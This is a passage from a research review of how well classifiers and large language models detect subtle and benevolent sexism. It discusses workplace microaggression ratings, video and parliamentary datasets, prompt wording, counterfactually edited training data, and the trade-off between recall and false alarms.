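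| Two men complain that they can't joke as before now that a woman is joining the team | 4.36 | 4.94 |
| A man tells a woman who doesn't want children that her instinct will kick in | 4.33 | 4.94 |
| A man defends calling a woman a bitch because he calls men that too | 4.13 | 4.70 |
| A man tells a woman that she is more of a mother than a team leader | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| A woman tells another woman, who has met her sales targets, to smile more | 3.04 | 4.66 |
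| A man suggests that a woman send a colleague her picture to get a faster reply | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| A man calls a programmer lucky because companies are desperate to hire women | 3.71 | 4.73 |
| Control: sending an updated file | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Control: adding notes to a shared document | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The models gave higher average ratings than people did on all eight microaggressions. All 560 of the models' ratings for these dialogues were 4 or 5. People chose 4 or 5 in 80 per cent of cases, 3 in 7 per cent, and 1 or 2 in 13 per cent.

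The only dialogue with a gendered insult got one of the models' lowest average ratings, while the remark about being more of a mother than a team leader got a 5 every time. If the models relied on abusive wording, one would expect the opposite. The insult may be a special case, since the speakers are arguing about the word. But several of the other remarks are backhanded compliments or politely stated stereotypes, similar to those that detectors trained on labelled posts tend to miss.

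People's ratings varied with gender and experience. The largest difference between genders was for the instruction to smile more, which men rated 2.32 on average, women 3.07 and non-binary participants 3.68. On four of the eight dialogues, people who had experienced microaggressions at work gave significantly higher ratings than people who hadn't. The models' ratings were usually closest to those of non-binary participants who had experienced microaggressions at work, the group that gave the highest ratings overall.

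Lagos Rojas and colleagues warn against treating the models' higher ratings as greater sensitivity. People tied their answers to details, such as whether a woman was present to hear the joke, and expressed uncertainty in 8 per cent of their explanations. The models mostly named a general harm, such as reinforcing stereotypes, and expressed uncertainty in one of 560 explanations. That difference may partly reflect the prompt, which limited each explanation to 150 characters, leaving little room for caveats.

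A bigger weakness here is that both controls are very easy. Neither involves gender, so a model that flagged every remark about gender would have got much the same results. A harder control would be a manager praising a woman's sales figures, or a colleague congratulating her on becoming a mother. The study shows that the models rarely overlook these microaggressions, but without such controls it doesn't show that they can tell them apart from harmless remarks.

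Large language models may raise false alarms. Lagos Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Movva, Koh and Pierson in which GPT-4 rated as unsafe some conversations that human annotators considered harmless. Many of these involved positive stereotypes, such as compliments on a group's supposed traits. By the psychologists' definition, GPT-4 may have been right about some of them, but a comparison with the human labels would still count them as false alarms rather than missed sexism.

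### Stereotypes in videos

In *MuSeD*, De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues (2025) collected 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and BitChute, a video site with little moderation, and asked language models whether each one was sexist. Their definition of sexism includes discrimination against LGBTQ+ people. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified about 80 per cent of the videos correctly from the words alone, and 84 per cent when it also received still images.

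De Grazia and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the videos GPT-4o got wrong involved implicit sexism, such as stereotypes. In one, a man demonstrates two ways of sitting and presents one as correct for men. The researchers conclude that models detect explicit sexism well but struggle with implicit cases. The 20 per cent figure doesn't establish this, because they don't report how common implicit sexism is in the dataset. Nearly half of the videos in the dataset are sexist. If two-fifths of those were implicitly sexist, they would make up about 20 per cent of all the videos, and GPT-4o would misclassify them at the average rate.

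That proportion is quite plausible. *Beyond Binary Classification* added labels for types of sexism to the same 400 videos, and stereotypes were the most common type. The human annotators also found implicit cases harder. Their agreement (kappa) on the implicit videos was 0.61 in one team and 0.70 in the other, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for the whole dataset.

*Beyond Binary Classification* also added 428 YouTube Shorts, bringing the FineMuSe dataset to 828 videos. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best when it received both words and images, with 86 per cent accuracy on the original videos and 84 per cent on the new ones. When the models had to name the type of sexism, they did best on stereotypes and the denial of inequality, and both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had an F1 above 0.69 on each. Models that depended on insults would be unlikely to do so well on stereotypes.

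The researchers describe the best models as competitive with human annotators at identifying nuanced sexism, but they don't give a human score on the same measure, so the evidence is indirect. On the TikTok and BitChute videos, Claude's labels for stereotypes correlated at 0.70 with the annotators' majority vote, while the annotators' agreement with each other on stereotypes was 0.52 in one team and 0.64 in the other. These statistics aren't strictly comparable, and a majority vote is easier to match than one person's judgement. Still, Claude seems to agree with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

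In the other comparison, three experts wrote short justifications for the labels on 100 videos, then rated a mixture of human and Claude justifications without knowing which was which. The only significant difference was that one expert found the human justifications more relevant. This suggests that Claude can justify a label convincingly, which is a different skill from choosing the right label.

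Claude did much worse on objectification, where its correlation with the annotators was 0.15 on the TikTok and BitChute videos. It often detected a stereotype in the speech but missed the accompanying sexualised images. But the objectification labels are doubtful, because agreement between annotators was 0.28 in one team and slightly below zero in the other.

### Sexism in long speeches

The parliamentary study tests more directly whether a language model can find benevolent sexism. As the previous section described, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of both hostile and benevolent sexism. When it flagged a speech, it was usually right, with a precision between 0.77 and 0.86. Of the 14 speeches it flagged as hostile, 12 matched the human labels. Of the 32 it flagged as benevolent, the published recall implies that about 25 matched, while the published kappa implies 23.

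In the workplace test, the older Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave every microaggression a 4 or 5, while in the parliamentary test the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious and missed many sexist speeches. The length of the texts may explain part of this difference. The workplace dialogues are two or three lines long, while the median parliamentary speech has 890 words and perhaps one sexist sentence.

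Claude may never have been asked whether some of the missed speeches were sexist. The first prompt was supposed to remove speeches unrelated to women's political rights, but the published precision and recall for that step imply that Claude also removed about 25 relevant ones. If the validation test followed the same two steps, any sexism in those speeches counted as missed.

Relevance was sometimes hard for people to judge too. In a 1941 speech, the minister Ernest Bevin explained that the government would exclude married women from compulsory military service. One annotator considered the speech irrelevant and not sexist, and the other labelled it benevolent sexism. After discussing it, they settled on benevolent sexism. Claude had no such discussion, so the final labels were a demanding standard for it.

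Across the whole collection, Claude flagged 706 relevant speeches for benevolent sexism and 392 for hostile sexism, including 212 for both. Among speeches that supported women's political rights but contained sexism, it labelled 81 per cent as containing only benevolent sexism. Low recall makes these figures unreliable as counts, but a detector that recognised only hostility would be unlikely to produce them.

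### How much the instructions matter

The two video studies happen to allow a comparison of prompts, because both tested several of the same models on the same 400 videos, using labels from annotators who had watched the full video. The 2025 prompt required only a judgment of whether the video was sexist, while the later prompt also required the type of sexism and a justification. The table shows the percentage of videos that each model classified correctly.

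| Model | Input | Yes-or-no question only | Type and justification as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Words | 75% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Words and images | 83% | 86% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Words | 69% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | Words | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Words and images | 84% | 80% |

With a reworded prompt, LLaMA-3-70B gained 14 percentage points and Claude gained 10, while GPT-4o got slightly worse. Other details of the set-up may also have changed between the studies, so the prompt may not account for all of the difference. Still, the gains for LLaMA and Claude are larger than the gap between many competing models, so a single zero-shot score is weak evidence of what a model can recognise.

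Definitions also seem to affect detection. *Beyond Binary Classification* reports that in earlier work on these videos, a fuller definition of sexism, which mentioned forms such as stereotyping and the denial of inequality, improved detection by people and models. Lagos Rojas and colleagues cite a study by Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric on toxicity detection, in which removing the definition from the prompt substantially lowered recall. In the same study, supplying the surrounding conversation corrected 35 per cent of the models' errors.

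But a model doesn't necessarily apply a definition as written. The parliamentary prompt counted praise as benevolent sexism only if it justified restricting women's roles. Yet one of the published examples of benevolent sexism is a 1992 speech in which Ian Paisley welcomed a female Speaker of the House of Commons and said that women have a tenderness some men lack. Nothing in the quoted remark restricts women. The label fits Glick and Fiske's theory better than the prompt's definition, perhaps because the model had learned about the theory during pretraining.

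Telling a model whose viewpoint to adopt is even less reliable. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B classify the EXIST 2024 tweets, then compared the answers with the share of annotators who had called each tweet sexist. With no assigned viewpoint, Llama's answers correlated at 0.55 with the women's labels. When the prompts told it to answer as a woman or as a man, the correlation for its answers as a woman fell to 0.34. Gemini's stayed at 0.56. These are small models, and larger ones may be better at adopting a viewpoint, but a platform can't assume that a prompt will reproduce the judgement of the people a remark is about.

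### Has the problem gone away or moved?

On an optimistic reading of these results, broad pretraining and a written definition remove most of the gap between detecting overt and subtle sexism. Large models' pretraining data includes text about chivalry, stereotypes and even the ASI, so they would not need thousands of labelled compliments to recognise a sexist one. The workplace study, the good scores on stereotypes in videos, and Claude's similar recall on hostile and benevolent speeches all support this reading.

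A more pessimistic reading is that the difficulty has moved from the training data to defining sexism and accounting for context. Even when a model recognises a stereotype, whether it treats it as sexist enough to flag depends on the prompt, the length of the text and whose judgement counts as correct. This would explain how models from one company could flag every workplace dialogue but miss half of the parliamentary sexism, and why GPT-5.6 Terra raised false alarms in Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic study.

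Each reading seems right about part of the problem. Large models depend much less on abusive wording than the detectors in earlier sections, so the original explanation for missed benevolent sexism applies to them only weakly. The gaps in BeyondGender's Chinese texts and the parliamentary speeches suggest that it still applies, but most of the models' remaining errors look more like disagreements about where to set the threshold for sexism. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same set of sexist and harmless compliments under several definitions of sexism. If its recall and false alarms rose and fell together, the definitions would be shifting the model's threshold. If some definitions raised recall without causing more false alarms, they would be helping the model tell the compliments apart.

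The newest models in these studies are from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generations or of similar age, but by December 2026 the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. In Gajewska's Polish study, even GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 disagreed with an independent expert on more than a fifth of the sampled comments. Newer models will probably be better at finding one sexist sentence in a 900-word speech. They are less likely to resolve cases such as the instruction to smile more, which people rated 3.04 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

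## Experiments that change the training data

If a detector overlooks benevolent sexism because its training examples are missing or misleading, better examples should make the same model overlook less of it. Researchers can test this by training two copies of one model, one on the original data and one on data that includes better examples. The copies have the same design and pretraining, so those factors can't explain a difference in results. The two training sets should be the same size, because more data of almost any kind can help. Some of the test texts should come from a different source than the new examples, which may contain cues unrelated to sexism that the model learns to rely on.

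### Editing the sexism out of a text

Samory and colleagues paid crowdworkers 20 cents a time to remove the sexism from a text while changing as little as possible. For example, a worker could delete "not" from "women are usually not as smart as men", or change "smart" to "tall". The workers produced about 2,250 edited versions of 1,303 sexist texts. Annotators then checked the edits, and the researchers discarded the 2.3 per cent that still seemed sexist.

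The training formula for logistic regression shows how a pair like this changes the model's weights. Suppose the model gives both the sexist original and the first edit a probability of 0.8, because both mention women and men. Training on the original raises the weight of each word in it by 0.2η, and training on the edit lowers the weight of each word in it by 0.8η. "Women", "smart" and "men" appear in both, so they lose 0.6η overall, and only "not" gains weight. After enough pairs, the shared words stop predicting the label and the model has to rely on whatever differs.

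The difference within a pair may still be a poor guide to what makes a sentence sexist. A model that only adds up word weights would learn from this pair that "not" is a sign of sexism, and might flag "Women are not late." BERT could in principle learn that "not" matters here because of the words that follow it.

Samory and colleagues kept the dataset the same size by replacing half of the non-sexist class with edited counterparts. A training set of 1,000 texts would contain 500 sexist texts, 250 ordinary non-sexist ones and 250 edited ones. They also made a harder test set by replacing the whole non-sexist class with edited texts.

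A logistic regression model trained on the benevolent, hostile and neutral tweets, without the edited ones, scored around 90 per cent F1 on the ordinary test tweets but below 70 per cent on the harder set. Both test sets contain the same kind of sexist tweets, so nearly all of the drop must come from false alarms. If the model still caught 90 per cent of the sexist tweets, a macro-F1 of 0.70 means it flagged about 48 of every 100 edited tweets. It had apparently learned features that tend to accompany sexism, which the edited tweets share.

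Models trained with crowdworkers' edits maintained or improved their scores on edited texts, but they may only have learned to recognise the edits. They also detected between 1 and 10 per cent more of the original sexist texts, depending on the dataset, which is more telling. But their overall advantage on the ordinary test sets was within the margin of error.

The questionnaire statements are the closest the experiment comes to testing subtle sexism, and training on edited examples raised BERT's score on them only from 0.60 to 0.63. Samory and colleagues say it is unclear which way of generating examples would help most with subtle sexism.

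### What the detectors learned from the edits

In the logistic regression model, "Kat" dropped out of the five words weighted most strongly against the "sexist" label, and "people", "kid" and "person" took the top three places. "Women" entered the five strongest signs of sexism with a weight of 3.19, and "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28. "Love" moved only from −1.28 to −1.02, so this warm word still counted as evidence that a text was not sexist.

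*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain the change. It reports that 79 per cent of the edits added or removed a gendered word, while only 10 per cent involved a negation. In one pair, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport." The edited sentence is not sexist, but a model could learn from the pair that the word "females" made the original sexist.

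They also tested models on English posts from the EXIST 2021 competition, a different collection. Both versions of BERT trained on the same number of texts, half of them sexist. With edits in the non-sexist class, macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on the EXIST posts but fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on held-out texts from the original collection. One would expect this pattern if BERT had been relying on cues peculiar to the original collection, because losing them would lower its score slightly on that collection and raise it elsewhere.

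### More sexism caught, more false alarms

A detector that treats gendered words as signs of sexism will flag harmless posts about women. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured how often this happens. They tested models on 1,178 sexist and 1,046 non-sexist EXIST posts that contain gendered words, and on the HateCheck test cases about women. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless texts that a model flagged.

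| Test texts | Model | Recall without edits | Recall with edits | False alarm rate without edits | False alarm rate with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| EXIST | BERT | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| HateCheck | BERT | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

BERT's recall nearly doubled on the EXIST posts, but false alarms increased so much that part of the gain must come from flagging more posts whether or not they were sexist. On HateCheck, its recall rose by 16 points and its false alarm rate by 17, so there is little evidence that it got better at telling sexist texts from harmless ones.

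A rough calculation suggests that the same may be largely true of the EXIST result. If BERT's scores for sexist and harmless posts followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold of the version trained without edits until it flagged 37 per cent of harmless posts would have raised its recall to about 0.62. The version trained with edits reached 0.67. The real scores may not follow such curves, but comparing recall at equal false alarm rates would test the edits more fairly than comparing it at each model's own threshold.

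The type of edit also matters. Sen and colleagues trained separate models on edits that changed a gendered word and on edits that didn't. On texts from the original collection that contain gendered words, logistic regression had a false alarm rate of 0.35 when trained on edits to gendered words, 0.23 when trained on other edits, and 0.24 when trained without edits. On HateCheck, BERT raised the most false alarms after training on edits to gendered words. Sen and colleagues recommend using a mixture of edit types. They also point out that false alarms might affect people who report or protest against abuse, because their harmless posts can contain gendered words.

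These are all overall scores. EXIST includes stereotypes as well as insults, and nobody has reported how much of the extra recall came from each.

### Edits by language models

Writing edits by hand takes time, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tried using three language models instead. To see how well this would work without human labour, they assumed without checking that every automatic edit had removed the sexism.

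Edits meant to remove sexism from a sentence often failed to do so. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", a model called Polyjuice returned "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and just as sexist. Labeling this sentence "not sexist" in a training set could make a detector miss subtle sexism. ChatGPT replaced the same original sentence with a statement of having no preference between female and male teachers. This edit removes the sexism but keeps the word "female", so it gives a detector an example of a text that mentions women without being sexist.

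Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each kind of edit and tested it on several other datasets. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, helped little. ChatGPT's edits were almost as useful as people's, and for sexism a mixture of human and automatic edits gave the best average score. The comparison used macro-F1, which doesn't measure false alarms separately, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's edits also reduced them. These language models are several generations old, so current ones would probably fail less often, but someone would still need to check a sample of their edits.

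### Extra examples for rare categories

Edited counterparts add only harmless texts to the training set. Khan and colleagues added sexist ones instead, which tests the missing-examples explanation more directly. They chose the five rarest categories in EDOS, including backhanded compliments (64 training comments) and condescending explanations (47). They gave GPT-4o each comment with the definition of its category and asked for three variations that kept the sexist meaning and sounded like Reddit or Gab. This produced about 1,300 new comments. They then trained three models on the enlarged dataset and combined their predictions by vote, using the prediction of one of the three, Mistral-7B, to break ties.

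To find out whether the definitions mattered, they repeated the process with a plain prompt that only asked for more examples.

The researchers also designed a method called contextual semantic expansion for comments that a first model had misclassified. A language model wrote a short analysis of each comment's tone, context, stereotypes and intent, and the researchers attached it to the comment before training. According to the analysis of "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible", the compliment implies that most women are not sensible. The table shows the macro-F1 of the three voting models.

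| Training data | Sexist or not | Eleven categories |
|---|---|---|
| EDOS only | 0.860 | 0.521 |
| With variations from the plain prompt | 0.878 | 0.560 |
| With variations from prompts containing definitions | 0.873 | 0.602 |
| With analyses of misclassified comments | 0.882 | 0.564 |

In the eleven-category task, the plain prompt accounts for about half of the gain from 0.521 to 0.602, and the definitions account for the rest. The subtle categories did benefit, and the models correctly named 8 more condescending explanations out of only 14 in the test set. But this task tests whether models can name the type of sexism, which is different from detecting it.

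For detection, the definitions gave no advantage over the plain prompt. Khan and colleagues report only the overall score, but the test set contains just 32 compliments and condescending explanations. Even if the original models had missed all of them and the new models had caught them all, macro-F1 would have risen by only about 0.012, so some of the largest gain, 0.022, must have come from other kinds of sexism.

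Both methods call for caution. The new compliments are all variations on 64 originals, and the three annotators never agreed unanimously on a comment in that category, so GPT-4o may have multiplied some doubtful labels. The prompt for the written analyses includes the comment's category, so an analysis that describes a comment as patronising reveals its label, and a model could learn to rely on the analysis instead of the comment. It is also puzzling that Khan and colleagues count 2,518 missed sexist comments in the training data, 74 per cent of the sexist comments there, when the same model scored 0.85 on the test set.

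Alajmi and Pergola also changed how a small model trained before they passed its uncertain cases to larger ones. They added other datasets, gave errors on rare categories more weight, and adjusted the threshold. The score for detecting sexism rose from 0.78 to 0.90, but the small model was still poor at identifying backhanded compliments. Performance on that category improved greatly only when larger models discussed the uncertain cases, without any new training examples. A shortage of labelled backhanded compliments may therefore matter much more for a small model than for a large one.

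### Changing how a model compares texts

*An Adaptive Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Implicit Sexism Detection* leaves the examples alone and changes what the model learns from them. RoBERTa first turns each post into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that the similarity of two posts can be calculated from their lists. Ordinary training only asks whether each label is right. Contrastive learning adds a second penalty, which is small when posts with the same label are similar to each other and posts with different labels are not. For one post and one other post with the same label, the penalty is

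−log(e^(s/τ) / Σe^(s′/τ)),

where *s* is the similarity of the two posts, the sum covers the similarities *s′* to all the other posts in the batch, and τ is a constant.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains a sexist compliment and only two other posts, a sexist insult and a harmless compliment. The sexist compliment has a similarity of 0.8 to the insult and 0.6 to the harmless compliment, so the penalty is 0.13. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the penalty falls to about 0.002. The method could therefore teach a model to separate two compliments that sound alike.

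A sexist insult and a sexist compliment may have so little in common that training the model to treat them as similar does more harm than good. The method therefore pairs two posts with the same label only if their similarity already exceeds a threshold. It also gives the model scores for sentiment, emotion and toxicity, and adds a component that puts more weight on important words.

On the EXIST 2021 posts in English and Spanish, the full system had a macro-F1 of 0.791. The right baseline is the same system without the contrastive penalty, which scored 0.777. The gain of 0.014 depends on the threshold. The full system got its best score at 0.7, but at 0.5 it scored 0.778, hardly better than without the penalty. The best earlier system scored 0.787. BERT scored 0.730, but it isn't a fair baseline because it is a weaker model than the version of RoBERTa used here.

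Despite the paper's title, none of these figures is for implicit sexism alone. Removing the toxicity scores lowered the result to 0.778, a larger drop than from removing the sentiment or emotion scores. Toxicity scorers mainly recognise hostility, so some of the system's success probably comes from detecting overt sexism.

### Supplying background knowledge

A detector may miss sexism when it doesn't know who a comment is about or what a piece of slang means. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking up such facts helps. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, without further training, so the study changed the information in the prompt and not the training data.

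Their system searches Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, or two academic books on misogyny and anti-feminism for background to each comment. It adds the most relevant sentences to the prompt. The model then decides whether the comment is misogynistic and explains what it implies.

The researchers tested the system on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments about news stories and 2,344 English messages, all labelled as implicitly misogynistic. Recall on the Italian comments was at best 0.84 from the comment alone, rising to 0.89 with the news headline and 0.92 with passages from the feminist books. The headline helped at least as much as the search, which fits the view that some subtle sexism cannot be recognised without context.

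On the English messages, recall was 0.97 without search, but fell to 0.81 with slang definitions and 0.72 with the feminist books. Crescenzi and colleagues point out that many of these messages are crude jokes or contain slurs, so classifying them required little background, and an irrelevant passage may have interfered.

This is the only study in this section that measures detection on implicit texts alone, but it includes no harmless texts, so it can't measure false alarms. Detection may have risen on the Italian comments because the model got better at recognizing implicit misogyny, or only because a prompt full of material about misogyny made it more likely to label any text misogynistic.

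The explanations are better evidence of understanding. Two of the researchers compared explanations for 100 texts in each language without knowing which system had written them. They rated how well each explanation fitted the text and the evidence on a scale from 0 to 2. The Italian explanations scored 0.59 without a search and 0.93 with the feminist books, while the English ones barely differed, at 1.35 and 1.36. One Italian comment was an ironic remark about female superiority. Without help, the model took it as a sincere statement about women's awareness and independence, but it recognised the suspicion behind the praise when given a passage from the books. That comment was hostility disguised as a compliment, and detecting sexism in a sincere belief that women are morally superior might need a different kind of background.

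### Evidence about the cause

Misleading cues are the best-supported explanation. In the experiments with edited counterparts, changing the harmless texts made BERT catch more sexism in another collection, even though the model, the size of the dataset and the share of sexist texts stayed the same and no new kind of sexism was added. A lack of sexist examples can't explain that improvement. But misleading cues can make a detector miss overt sexism as well as subtle sexism, so the result doesn't explain why benevolent sexism in particular would be harder to detect.

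The evidence on missing examples is weaker. GPT-4o's variations helped models classify rare kinds of sexism, but detection is reported only as an overall score, which doesn't separate out any improvement on those kinds. A direct test would measure recall on benevolent sexism before and after the change, along with false alarms on harmless praise. None of these experiments does this. The small change in the weight of "love" suggests that the existing edits would do little about reversed sentiment.

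The main drawback of training with edits is more false alarms. If 1 in 100 posts mentioning women were sexist, the EXIST results suggest that training BERT with edits would catch about 31 more sexist posts in every 10,000 posts but wrongly flag about 2,080 more harmless ones. A platform that sends flagged posts to human moderators might accept some extra work to catch more sexism, but probably not that much. A platform that removes posts automatically shouldn't accept so many false alarms. Broader safety training, by contrast, mostly reduced false alarms in Gajewska's Polish study.

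Better edits might reduce this problem. "Women have a purer moral sense than men" could become "Women have a lower average height than men", which keeps both gendered words and the comparison but removes the stereotype. Replacing "women" with "priests" would be easier, but it could teach the detector to treat the word "women" itself as a sign of sexism.

Labelling is affordable by comparison. Samory and colleagues paid 6 cents for each judgement and used five annotators per text, so an edit and its check would cost about 50 cents, or $500 for 1,000 edits. Finding 1,000 benevolent texts to edit would cost more, because annotators confirmed only 27 per cent of Jha and Mamidi's benevolent tweets as sexist. At that rate, researchers would have to label about 3,700 candidates, for roughly $1,100. The confirmed texts would also be the ones that most annotators already recognise as sexist, so the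 training data would still include few of the compliments that people tend to miss.
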